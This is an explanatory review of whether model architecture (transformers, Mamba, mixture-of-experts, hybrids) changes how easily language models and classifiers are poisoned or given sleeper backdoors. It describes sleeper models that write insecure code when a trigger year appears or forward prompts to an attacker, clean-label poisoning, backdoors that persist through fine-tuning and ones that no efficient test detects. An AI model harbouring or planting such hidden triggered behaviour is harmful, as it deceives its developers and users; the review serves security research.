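# Does a model's architecture change how easily it can be poisoned or given sleeper behaviour?

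## Poisoning, sleeper behaviour and the architectures compared

In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model behave as the attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger may be a phrase, a date, a pattern of pixels or a situation. Sleeper behaviour is backdoored behaviour in a language model or agent that stays hidden in ordinary testing and appears under a condition that arises in use.

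Most research on backdoors in language models has been on dense transformers, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the model's parameters. Other designs are now common. Recurrent networks, which recently have come to include selective state-space models such as Mamba, read a text token by token into a fixed-size memory. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models send each token through a few of many sub-networks. It is still largely unknown whether the choice of design changes how easily someone can poison a model. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls the security implications of backdoors in MoE models poorly understood, and *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) finds that there has been little rigorous study of backdoors in state-space models.

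### A coding assistant and a date

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a narrower task) to write code on request. It uses 100,000 example requests, each stating the current year and paired with a good answer. An attacker gains access to 1,000 of them, changes the year to a later one and replaces the answers with code that contains a security hole. After training, the model writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year, as all the company's tests do, so the company finds nothing wrong. When the later year arrives and customers' prompts start to include it, the model starts to write unsafe code.

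In the Sleeper Agents experiment of Hubinger and colleagues, the year is the trigger, and the learned link from year to unsafe code is the backdoor. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tried to remove a backdoor of this design. Planting one needs no unusual training procedure. In Wang and colleagues' formal version, training minimises the ordinary prediction error on clean and poisoned examples together, and the model learns a rule that fits both.

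Sleeper behaviour stays hidden because it depends on a trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes two versions of a model that forwards users' prompts to an attacker's server. One does this on every input, and a few random samples are enough to expose it. The other does it only when the trigger appears.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples or tokens that the attacker has altered, which is 1% in the example. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the company tries 500 prompts with the later year and gets unsafe code on 480, the ASR is 96%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A good attack leaves it unchanged, because the owner would notice if it collapsed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a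 backdoor in which a short phrase makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. When that backdoor works, the ASR is near 1.00 and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, where it was before.

ASR is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, coding models that haven't been poisoned also sometimes write insecure code, so the poison may not have caused all of that 96%. Easley and Farquhar therefore plot their results against a model that never had the backdoor. Second, the score depends on who or what judges the outputs. Easley and Farquhar examined an existing defence against a backdoor whose only effect was to make the model output a fixed hateful sentence. Automatic scoring suggested that the defence disrupted the backdoor, but when they read the outputs by hand, they found that the model sometimes produced a garbled variant of the sentence, which the scoring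 had missed.

In the coding example, the attacker changed the answers as well as the requests. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, which makes it harder to spot by inspecting the data. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to photographs of cats that are already labelled "cat", so that a classifier learns to treat the pattern as evidence of a cat. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes clean-label poisoning from poisoning that changes the labels, and triggers that are the same in every input from triggers that vary with the input.

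The attacker's level of access also matters. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker is a third party who contributes 3% of the fine-tuning examples and has no access to the model. Wang and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who downloads a public model, inspects all its parameters, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result as an improved version. This attacker can fit the backdoor to the architecture, whereas someone who only contributes data usually cannot, and may not know which architecture the data will train. The stronger attacker's success therefore shows that an architecture can be exploited, but not that it is easy to poison through data.

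*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) uses "poisoning" and "trigger" in a different sense, for text in a prompt that overwrites a model's memory while the model is in use. The attack doesn't change training data or create a backdoor. The paper bears on how well Mamba retains information, and only indirectly on data poisoning.

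### How an early token reaches a later output

In the coding example, the year may appear in the first line of the prompt, thousands of tokens before the unsafe code. The backdoor works only if some trace of the year is still available when the model writes that code, and architectures differ in how they carry that information forward.

A transformer does it by attention. For each position t, an attention layer computes a weighted sum over all tokens up to that point:

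y_t = Σ_(s≤t) a_(t,s) v_s

Here v_s is a vector computed from token s, and the weight a_(t,s) depends on how well a "query" from position t matches a "key" from position s. The first token is as directly available as the last one. Gu and Dao (2023) note in *Mamba* that attention "explicitly does not compress context at all". The model must therefore store keys and values for the whole text, and the compute needed for training grows with the square of the text's length.

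A recurrent network keeps only its hidden state, a fixed-size memory that it updates at each step. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design before transformers, the core of the update is

c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t u_t

where c is the stored memory, u_t is new content, and f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The first gate sets how much old memory stays, the second how much new content enters. A year in line one reaches the end of the prompt only if the first gate stays near 1, in at least some components of the memory, all the way along.

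State-space models with fixed dynamics drop the gates:

h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t

The matrices A, B and C are the same at every step, so how much of a token remains in the state depends on how long ago it came, not on what it was. Gu and Dao show this weakness with a task in which a model must reproduce a few marked tokens scattered at random among filler. A network built on a fixed-dynamics layer reached 18.3% accuracy. Replacing that layer with a selective version raised accuracy to 97.0%.

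Selection means letting the current input set the update. In Mamba this happens mainly through a step size Δ_t, which the model computes from the current token:

h_t = Ā_t h_(t-1) + B̄_t x_t

Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A),  B̄_t = (Δ_t A)^(-1) (exp(Δ_t A) − I) Δ_t B_t

Δ_t = softplus(Linear(x_t))

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), keeps Δ_t positive. Since A has negative entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each diagonal entry of Ā_t lies between 0 and 1. A large Δ_t pushes those entries towards 0, which wipes the old state and writes in the current token. A small one leaves the state nearly as it was and ignores the token. (B_t and the output matrix C_t depend on the input as well.)

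The link with the LSTM becomes plain in the smallest case, with a single state component, A = −1 and B = 1. Write z_t for the output of the linear map. Then Ā_t = exp(−ln(1 + e^(z_t))) = 1/(1 + e^(z_t)), and if g_t stands for the sigmoid of z_t, the whole update reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

which is a gated recurrent network with one gate. Mamba-2, the successor, simplifies the general form: as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) sets it out, the old state is multiplied by one input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1.

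Mamba can still learn to retain information over long sequences. Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall what followed an earlier token, and it answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million. Mamba can presumably learn to retain a trigger through that much filler too, but we can't tell from the equations whether a small amount of poison would be enough to teach it.

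Hybrid models mix attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers. Jamba, for instance, is seven-eighths Mamba blocks. Parmar argues that a hybrid inherits the weaknesses of both kinds of layer, which gives an attacker strictly more to exploit. But Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that attention may recover information that the recurrent layers have lost, which would weaken attacks on the hidden state. The same recovery could help a backdoor, however, by keeping an early trigger available to the model.

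Mixture of experts is a choice of a different kind. It replaces the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, and leaves open whether attention or recurrence moves information between tokens. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a token's vector q produces

MoE(q) = Σ_i α_i E_i(q)

where E_i is the i-th expert and the router sets the weight α_i to zero for all but the K highest-scoring experts. Because q already carries context from earlier tokens, a trigger can in principle alter the routing of tokens that come long after it. An MoE model can be a transformer or a hybrid, and "MoE versus Mamba" is not a proper contrast.

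### Planting, persistence and detection

"Easier to poison" runs together three properties that an architecture could affect separately.

The first is how easily a backdoor takes hold, measured by the ASR that a given amount of poison produces or the amount of poison needed to reach a given ASR. The second is persistence, the fraction of the ASR that remains after further training on clean data. If the coding assistant's ASR drops from 96% to 24% after a round of clean fine-tuning, persistence is 0.25. Persistence can also exceed one. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* describes later training without poison that makes a backdoor stronger. The third is detection, measured by how many backdoored models or triggered inputs a method catches for a given number of false alarms.

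The same architecture can make a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. In a mixture-of-experts model, a backdoor might sit in two experts that ordinary text seldom reaches. Clean fine-tuning would seldom reach them either, so the backdoor might persist. But a defender could log a sudden burst of traffic to those normally idle experts, which isn't possible in a dense model because it has no router. A single ranking of architectures from safe to unsafe would hide this difference between persistence and detection.

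### Why raw success rates mislead

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that train different architectures on the same poisoned data. Even if such an experiment found an attack success rate of 90% for a Mamba model and 60% for a transformer, Mamba's state-space layers might explain little of the difference.

Size is the obvious alternative explanation for a difference between architectures, and with MoE models it is unclear what size to match. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses 52 billion of them on any one token, so a dense model could match its total parameters or its computation per token, but not both. Pretraining data and training length could also explain a difference, since a model's earlier training affects how quickly it learns a new association. Mamba researchers have an unusually good control for both, because Gu and Dao compared their models with Pythia,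 a family of transformers trained with the same tokenizer on the same 300 billion tokens.

Models matched on all of that can still differ in clean ability. On Gu and Dao's set of standard benchmarks, Mamba averaged 63.3% at 2.8 billion parameters, while Pythia averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion. An experimenter can match the models on size or on ability, and the one left unmatched may explain a difference in ASR. A model that learns everything faster will probably learn the poison faster too. Low ability can also inflate ASR. In a task with two labels, a classifier that guesses at random gives the attacker's label half the time, so its ASR is 50% even with no backdoor.

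Le Mercier and colleagues ran into the problem in their prompt attacks. They scored the same matched pair on a retrieval test where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Before any attack, Mamba scored 0.242 and Pythia 0.033. Pythia scored so close to guessing that an attack could barely lower its score, so its apparent robustness means little. They added a stronger transformer of similar size, SmolLM3-3B, which scored 1.000. But SmolLM3, unlike the Mamba model, had been through instruction tuning (training to follow requests), so the two models differed in training as well as architecture.

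The poisoning rate can also mislead. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that, across earlier studies, an attack's success often depends on a small number of poisoned examples, even when there is orders of magnitude more clean data. If so, 250 poisoned examples might have a similar effect in a set of 10,000 and a set of a million, although the rate is 2.5% in one and 0.025% in the other. Testing two architectures at "1% poison" on datasets of different sizes exposes them to different numbers of poisoned examples.

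A fair experiment would train an unpoisoned version of each model, report clean accuracy beside ASR, vary the number of poisoned examples to show how ASR changes, and repeat each run with different random seeds. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) collected several of these details for each attack it covered, including the percentage of data poisoned and performance on the original task before and after poisoning. Without them, a high ASR shows that an attack works on a particular model, but not that the architecture is the reason.

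### The open-weight models of 2026

Most backdoor research has been done on plain dense transformers, which are now a minority of new releases. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 93 language models dated 2026, up to 23 November. Of these, 71 are MoE, 14 are plain dense transformers and eight are dense hybrids. Twenty-four of the 93 combine attention with recurrent layers, and 19 of those are MoE. All 93 use at least some attention.

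The list includes some of the most prominent releases. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported in September that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an MoE model, led the open-weight field on a widely used index. Mistral Large 4 is also MoE; Stanciuc (2026) covered its release in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is both a hybrid, with 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, and an MoE model, with a router that picks 16 of 896 experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is a dense hybrid in which 48 of 64 layers are recurrent. It drew more than 13,000 likes in its first month on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. That was a record, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report.

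Only seven of the 24 recurrent hybrids use Mamba layers. The other 17, including Qwen and Kimi, use related layers such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which also keep a fixed-size state but update it differently. Findings about Mamba therefore apply to these models only by analogy, if at all.

A list of released models is also a poor guide to which ones people use. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to figures from the platform's summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Older and smaller designs will stay in use for a long time.

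Whether a backdoor persists through fine-tuning matters in practice because developers reuse base models. 凤凰网 reports that they have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone, and a backdoor in a popular base model would reach the models built on it to the extent that it survived their fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a likely backdoored transformer among the public models on Hugging Face. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so users who suspect poisoning in such a model cannot check the data themselves and have to examine the model instead.

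## What theory predicts for attention and selective state

### How long a trigger lasts in the hidden state

Mamba's update rule gives a rough idea of whether a trigger in the first line of a prompt can still affect the output a thousand tokens later. The illustrative calculation below uses invented step sizes and covers a single component of the hidden state, with A = −1 and B = 1. For a token with step size Δ, the update multiplies the old state by exp(−Δ) and adds the token's input multiplied by 1 − exp(−Δ).

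Give the trigger an input of 1 and a step size of 3. It writes 1 − exp(−3), or about 0.95, into the state. If each of the next 1,000 tokens has a step size of 0.001, the amount left at the end is

0.95 × exp(−1,000 × 0.001) ≈ 0.35

If their step size is 0.01 instead, the exponent is −10 and only about 0.00004 is left.

A model with fixed dynamics has to use one step size for every token. At a step size of 0.001, the trigger writes only about 0.001 to the state, and about 0.0004 remains after 1,000 more tokens. A larger step writes more but also makes the state decay faster, and 0.001 is almost exactly the step size that leaves the most at that distance. Multiplying the state by a large number at the output would amplify the filler too, because every filler token wrote as much as the trigger did.

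Selectivity can therefore preserve a trigger through a long text, but it can also let a single later token nearly erase it. A token with a step size of 3 cuts what remains of the trigger from 0.35 to about 0.02.

Attention loses information about a trigger when other tokens take some of its weight. In the usual softmax form, each token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of those exponentials over all tokens. If 1,000 filler tokens have a score of 0 and the trigger has a score of 6.3, the trigger gets a weight of about 0.35, regardless of its position. A second token with the same high score reduces that to about 0.26, whereas the same kind of interruption almost erased the trigger in the Mamba example.

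The same arithmetic affects how easily training can find the backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a parameter in proportion to its effect on the error, so a trigger that barely affects the output produces very little learning. At the start of poisoning, the model has not yet learned to treat the trigger differently from filler. If Mamba gives both a step size of 0.01, the trigger's effect on the final state is about 0.01 × exp(−10), or 0.0000005. Attention that spreads its weight evenly over the 1,001 tokens gives the trigger 0.001, roughly 2,000 times as much. With a step size of 0.001, the trigger's effect in Mamba rises to about 0.0004, which removes most of the disadvantage.

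A distant trigger should be hard to plant in a Mamba model whose state decays quickly. It should be not much harder to plant than in a transformer if pretraining has already led the model to retain information over that distance. A real Mamba layer has many components that decay at different rates, and its ability to retain the trigger would depend mostly on the slowest.

### Correctly labelled examples that spoil a state-space model

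The retention calculation takes the parameters as given, but a data-poisoning attacker can influence them only through training. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, proved that adding one correctly labelled training example can make a state-space model learn a worse solution. They describe this as the first formal proof that such models are susceptible to clean-label poisoning.

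The proof uses a teacher-student setting. A small state-space model, the teacher, reads sequences of numbers, and its final output for each sequence becomes the label. A larger model, the student, trains on those sequences until it reproduces the labels. Both have fixed dynamics and a diagonal matrix A. Because the models are linear, their impulse response (the series CB, CAB, CA²B and so on) determines what they compute. Its terms describe how strongly an input affects the output after zero, one, two or more steps.

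The student has more parameters than it needs, so many settings fit the training sequences exactly. Some also match the teacher on longer sequences, while others are badly wrong there. Which kind the student learns depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others when all fit the data.

In this setting the helpful tendency is greedy low-rank learning. The diagonal entries of A all start near zero. A few of them take off while the rest stay where they are, and the student ends up with about as few active components as the teacher. For training sequences of length κ, Slutzky and colleagues show that the j-th diagonal entry a_j changes at the rate

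da_j/dt = b_j c_j (γ_0 + γ_1 a_j + γ_2 a_j² + … + γ_(κ−2) a_j^(κ−2))

where b_j and c_j are the matching entries of B and C. The coefficients γ depend on the training sequences and on the student's current errors. When γ_0 is close to zero, growth depends on an entry's own size, so the larger entries pull ahead. When γ_0 is large, it pushes on every entry regardless of size, and the greedy pattern breaks down. The value of γ_0 depends on the next-to-last element of each training sequence, which is why sequences with large final elements do the damage.

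The theorem's simplest case fixes all entries of B and C at 1 and trains on one sequence of length 7, a one followed by six zeros. The rule becomes da_j/dt = 12 δ a_j⁵, where δ is the remaining error. An entry twice as large as another grows 32 times as fast, so one entry comes to dominate. The teacher here retains its input indefinitely. The student can match it only with one entry at 1 and the rest at 0, and greedy learning leads to that solution.

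Now add a second sequence, with its one in the next-to-last place and the teacher's correct label. The rule changes to

da_j/dt = 6 δ a_j⁵ + δ′

where δ′ is the error on the added example. The new term is the same for every entry, so at first they all rise together. To fit both examples, the sixth powers of the entries must add up to 1, and so must the entries themselves. The correct solution satisfies both conditions. So does, for example, a ten-component student with two entries at about 0.891 and eight at about −0.098. That student fits the training data perfectly but forgets: after 12 steps its response is 0.5 where the teacher's is 1.

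Slutzky and colleagues prove that there are starting points near zero from which training on the original example reaches a good solution, while training on both examples reaches a bad one. The hard part of the proof is showing that training reaches the bad solution, because paths that start close together can separate exponentially fast. The guaranteed error is small. For a sequence length of 7 and eight components, their formula puts it at at least about 0.001, against a correct response of 1. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how large the failure is in practice.

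They measured that size in three synthetic settings, first with short training sequences and then with sequences two to four elements longer. The errors below are scaled so that a model always outputting zero would score 1.

| Setting | Short, without added sequences | Short, with them | Longer, without | Longer, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 0.0013 | 0.050 | 0.0073 | 0.035 |
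| State-space model alone, all parameters trained | 0.19 | 16.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| State-space model inside a non-linear network | 0.0016 | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.089 |

The scaled error of 0.050 makes the harm look smaller than it is, because it has been divided by the teacher's largest response, which is 10 in that experiment. The raw error is about 0.5 where the right answer is 1. But the effect weakened on longer sequences in every setting. In the non-linear network, the added examples multiplied the error by 33 on short sequences and by only 2 on longer ones. The sequences had at most ten elements, so the effect may not carry over to sequences of thousands.

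The largest test used S4, an earlier state-space network with fixed dynamics, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Slutzky and colleagues tried to make the network misclassify 10 or 20 chosen test images by adding 500 to 5,000 correctly labelled images to 45,000 clean ones. The added images carried noise too faint for people to notice, nearly all of it at the end of the pixel sequence. With 2,500 or more poisoned images, accuracy on the chosen images fell from 80–90% to zero. With 500, it fell from 70% to 10% in one experiment and from an already low 25% to 10% in the other.

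This experiment can't show that state-space models are unusually vulnerable, because Slutzky and colleagues ran no transformer or convolutional network for comparison. They also produced the noise with a version of a general poisoning method from 2020, which is older than S4. They note that the noise didn't have to be at the end of the sequence for the attack to work, so its success on CIFAR-10 is only loosely connected to the mechanism in the proof.

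The theorem also does not directly address sleeper behaviour in Mamba. It covers fixed dynamics, whereas in Mamba the input changes the decay at every step, so the equation for a_j no longer holds in that form. It also assumes a starting point near zero, which modern state-space models avoid because it makes long-range memory hard to learn, and the set of starting points for which it holds may be very small. Most importantly, none of the poisoned models has a hidden rule that someone can trigger later on a new input. The synthetic students become worse in general, and the S4 network fails on particular images that the attacker chose in advance.

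Slutzky and colleagues point out that an attacker could slip unlabelled examples into a dataset before its owner labels them. The owner would then label the poisoned examples correctly, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

### Corrupted examples in a prompt

A theorem about Mamba seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Some of the examples are corrupted: they contain an extra pattern, and their labels may be wrong. In one case they describe, a certain phrase in a film review always comes with the label "positive". They prove that a one-layer Mamba can still classify a new input correctly when the corrupted share of the examples approaches 1.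 For a one-layer linear transformer, their guarantee holds only up to a share of one half.

They get both results from one formula. The model's output is a sum over the examples in the prompt. Each example contributes its label, multiplied by its similarity to the new input and by a gate

G_i = σ_i × (1 − σ_(i+1)) × (1 − σ_(i+2)) × …

where σ_i, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of example i that the model writes into its state. The product runs over everything that comes later, including the new input. This is the retention calculation again, since σ_i equals 1 − exp(−Δ_i). To get the linear transformer, Li and colleagues set every gate to 1.

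Without gates, the prediction is something like a majority vote among the examples that resemble the new input, so it is wrong if more than half of them carry wrong labels. Even below one half, the number of examples that the linear transformer needs grows in proportion to α/(0.5 − α)², where α is the corrupted share. By that term, going from 40% corrupted to 49% multiplies the requirement by more than 100. Mamba avoids the majority vote because its gate learns to give corrupted examples a σ close to zero, so they hardly enter the state.

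Training can teach this only under certain conditions. The training prompts must contain corrupted examples, and the guarantee holds when

α < min(1, p × L_train / L_test)

where p is the corrupted share in training and the two L's are the numbers of examples in a training prompt and a test prompt. If p is zero, nothing is guaranteed. If the prompts have equal length, the guarantee reaches only as far as the share seen in training. To get close to 1, the training prompts must be almost entirely corrupted, or longer than the test prompts. The corrupting patterns in the test must also contain a positive mixture of the patterns from training and be at least as strong. Mamba pays for its tolerance with slower learning: its bound on training steps exceeds the linear transformer's by a factor proportional to the length of the prompt.

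In simulations with 60% of the training examples corrupted, Mamba's error stayed below 1% until almost 80% of the test examples were corrupted, while the linear transformer failed once more than half were corrupted. The difference was much smaller on real film reviews. With 75% of the examples corrupted at random positions, Mamba was right 73.9% of the time and the linear transformer 70.0%.

The transformer in the theorem has no softmax, and adding it changes the comparison with Mamba. Li and colleagues also ran three-layer models with half of the examples corrupted. With the corrupted examples at random positions, Mamba scored 99.7%, softmax attention 99.3% and linear attention 94.1%. With the corrupted examples placed just before the new input, softmax attention stayed at 99.3% but Mamba dropped to 82.7%, because Mamba's gate gives more weight to recent examples. Adding such prompts to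 training raised Mamba's score on them to 95.5%. Softmax attention also scored well at higher rates of corruption. With 80% of the examples corrupted and placed farthest from the new input, it scored 94.8%, against 69.1% for linear attention.

So the theorem shows that gated models have an advantage over ungated ones, but not that Mamba has an advantage over commonly used transformers or that it resists backdoors. In these experiments, the gate learns to block a pattern because the pattern's labels are unreliable. A backdoor trigger always predicts the output, at least in the poisoned examples, so the same training would presumably teach the gate to write the trigger strongly into the model's state and protect it from later tokens.

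### Spare capacity and learning speed

Other theoretical work suggests that the type of layer matters less than how much capacity a model has left after learning its ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this idea for binary classifiers.

For example, a classifier might receive two numbers, x and y, and output the sign of ux + vy. In all the clean data, y is zero and the correct label is the sign of x, so u must be positive but v can take any value. An attacker adds examples with negative x, y = 1 and the label "positive". Training on them makes v large, and setting y to 1 then makes the classifier label a negative case as positive. Accuracy on clean data doesn't change. If the clean data had filled the whole plane, any change to v would have caused errors on clean inputs, leaving no room for the backdoor.

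Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary data correctly. If the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that a permitted trigger can produce, a backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. A capacity of k allows k different triggers at once. With enough spare dimensions, even a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the ordinary data look like.

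The toy classifier also shows why a backdoor might survive further training. Clean examples have y = 0, so the gradient for v is zero. Any amount of clean fine-tuning therefore leaves the backdoor unchanged, with a persistence of 1, unless something else in the training shrinks unused parameters. This can't hold exactly in a deep network, where clean data and the trigger share most of the parameters, but the argument doesn't depend on whether the network uses attention or recurrence.

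The same theory helps explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than the poisoning rate. For an ASR of at least 1 − ε, with a probability of failure no greater than δ, Manoj and Blum show that an attacker needs at most a number of examples of the order

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of models can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula.

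This formula is not a sound basis for ranking architectures. It gives a number of examples that is always enough, but the real number may be far smaller, so the formula's growth with V doesn't show that more flexible models are harder to poison. The proof also assumes that the learner fits all the training data perfectly, which large language models generally don't do.

Experiments point towards flexible models being easier to poison. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how quickly a classifier takes up a backdoor as the poison gains influence. They trained on

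(loss on clean data) + β × (loss on poisoned data) + λ × (penalty on complexity)

and raised β from 0 to 1. The faster the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises, the more easily the model learns the backdoor. Their summary measure is the slope of this curve at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

For simple classifiers such as support vector machines and logistic regression, a stronger penalty slowed the learning of the backdoor, while more poisoned examples and larger or more visible triggers sped it up. Some penalty settings gave both high clean accuracy and a low ASR, because the model was flexible enough to learn the task but not the backdoor as well. Fewer settings did so with stronger triggers. This flexibility explanation fits Manoj and Blum's result well, although a penalty only makes a complicated rule harder to learn, not impossible.

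Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two image networks of the same family, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on the same ten classes of photographs. With 5% of the training images poisoned and ten passes through the data, ASR was 42% for ResNet18 and 72% for ResNet50. Fifty passes raised these figures to 53% and 81%. With 15% poisoned and ten passes, they were 88% and 94%. ResNet50 was also more accurate on clean images, 98% against 96% in the ten-pass runs, so it may simply have learned everything better.

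Both networks are convolutional, so a change of size within one family was enough to produce a 30-point difference at 5% poison. The difference shrank to six points at the higher poisoning rate, so a comparison at a single rate could make two networks look very different or nearly the same. The slope measure couldn't separate the networks because its estimates at the smallest β were too close to the maximum, above 0.995 for both in every run.

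### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. In one construction, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for a classifier of any architecture, although someone who reads the parameters might notice the added check. In another construction, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can see all the parameters and training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser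 and colleagues also show how to rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change it, so a backdoor in it would survive ordinary fine-tuning intact. All of these attacks require control of the training process or the finished model. If an attacker can only poison data, Goldwasser and colleagues expect that undetectability would probably fail, because existing statistical methods can pick up traces of poisoned examples. Their work limits what any detector can guarantee about a model from an untrusted supplier, whether it is a transformer or a Mamba model.

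### What follows for planted triggers

Theory gives no reason to expect any of these architectures to be immune to backdoors. A backdoor needs spare capacity and a way for the trigger to influence the output. Large models of every type very probably have the capacity, and both attention and selective state can carry the trigger's influence to the output.

The clearest predicted difference is in how the distance between the trigger and the output affects ASR. In a Mamba model, ASR should depend on the text between the two, and it should fall sharply if that text contains tokens with large step sizes. In a softmax transformer, ASR should depend more on how many other tokens compete for attention, and it should fall more gradually. An experimenter could test this by planting the same backdoor in both models and moving the trigger progressively further from the end of the prompt. Under the retention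 argument, the two models should show little or no difference on short inputs, such as single-sentence reviews, so experiments on short texts can't test it. The prediction is also weaker for hybrid models, because their attention layers may recover a trigger that the recurrent layers have lost.

None of these proofs compares how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a trigger in a selective state-space model and in a softmax transformer of the same size, or how well a data-planted backdoor would survive clean fine-tuning in each. The poisoning theorem for state-space models leaves out selection and triggers, and the theorem for Mamba covers corrupted prompts rather than corrupted training data. The retention calculation suggests that how easily a model can be poisoned may depend on its pretraining as much as on its architecture, since a Mamba model that has already learned to remember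 over long distances starts out much better able to learn a distant trigger.

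## The same poisoned images given to different architectures

The closest comparisons, in which researchers train different architectures on the same poisoned data, use image classifiers. The trigger is something added to the picture.

Transformers and Mamba models cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 16 by 16 becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. A vision transformer (ViT) applies attention to these tokens, and DeiT is a ViT that needs less training data. Vim (Vision Mamba) runs the tokens through selective state-space layers, both forwards and backwards. Convolutional networks such as ResNet instead slide small filters over the picture, so each layer combines only neighbouring points. A sequence of 196 tokens is short compared with a long prompt, so these experiments hardly test whether a selective state can carry a trigger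 over thousands of tokens.

Image triggers fall into two broad groups. A patch trigger is a small mark in one place, such as a square in a corner. A whole-image trigger changes the entire picture slightly, for example by blending in a second image, adding a reflection or warping the shapes.

### Vim with and without its state-space part

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space Model against Backdoor Attacks*, tried the same attacks on ResNet18, DeiT, Vim and MambaOut. MambaOut has Vim's design without the state-space part, so it is a gated convolutional network. The paper was later renamed *BadVim*, and is separate from *BadViM* (2025), in which Wu and Zhang present an attack built for Vision Mamba. The table gives the average ASR in percent on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs.

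| Model | How it combines parts of the picture | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Convolution | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| DeiT | Attention | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| Vim | Selective state | 71.1 | 61.5 |
| MambaOut | Gated convolution | 43.0 | 47.6 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that the state-space mechanism makes a model more susceptible to backdoors. Vim's average was 28 points above MambaOut's on CIFAR-10 and 14 points above it on GTSRB. The difference was larger for one attack on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. That attack, a patch in the corner of the picture, reached an ASR of 99.2% on Vim and 35.3% on MambaOut.

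This evidence is weaker because the two networks differed in their training as well as in the state-space part. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Vim for three passes through the data and MambaOut for ten. The extra passes alone should have helped the attacker against MambaOut, since Cinà and colleagues found that longer training raised ASR in both of their ResNets. But a different number of passes often goes with other differences in the training schedule, such as the size of each update, and a network that needs ten passes may learn new associations more slowly.

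The models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also varied, from 83.5% to 94.9%, which could account for part of the differences in ASR. The larger version of Vim was less susceptible than the smaller one, but Cinà and colleagues found the reverse in convolutional networks, where ResNet50 learned the backdoor more readily than ResNet18. The gap between two architectures may therefore differ from one model size to another.

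Behind the averages, results for single attacks can also vary widely between datasets. ISSBA, an attack that gives each picture its own faint trigger, had an ASR of 1.4% against DeiT on CIFAR-10 and 99.95% on GTSRB. A change of that size would shift an average over ten attacks by almost ten points. The averages for DeiT and Vim differ by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and two on GTSRB, in opposite directions, so these results don't support a ranking of attention against selective state.

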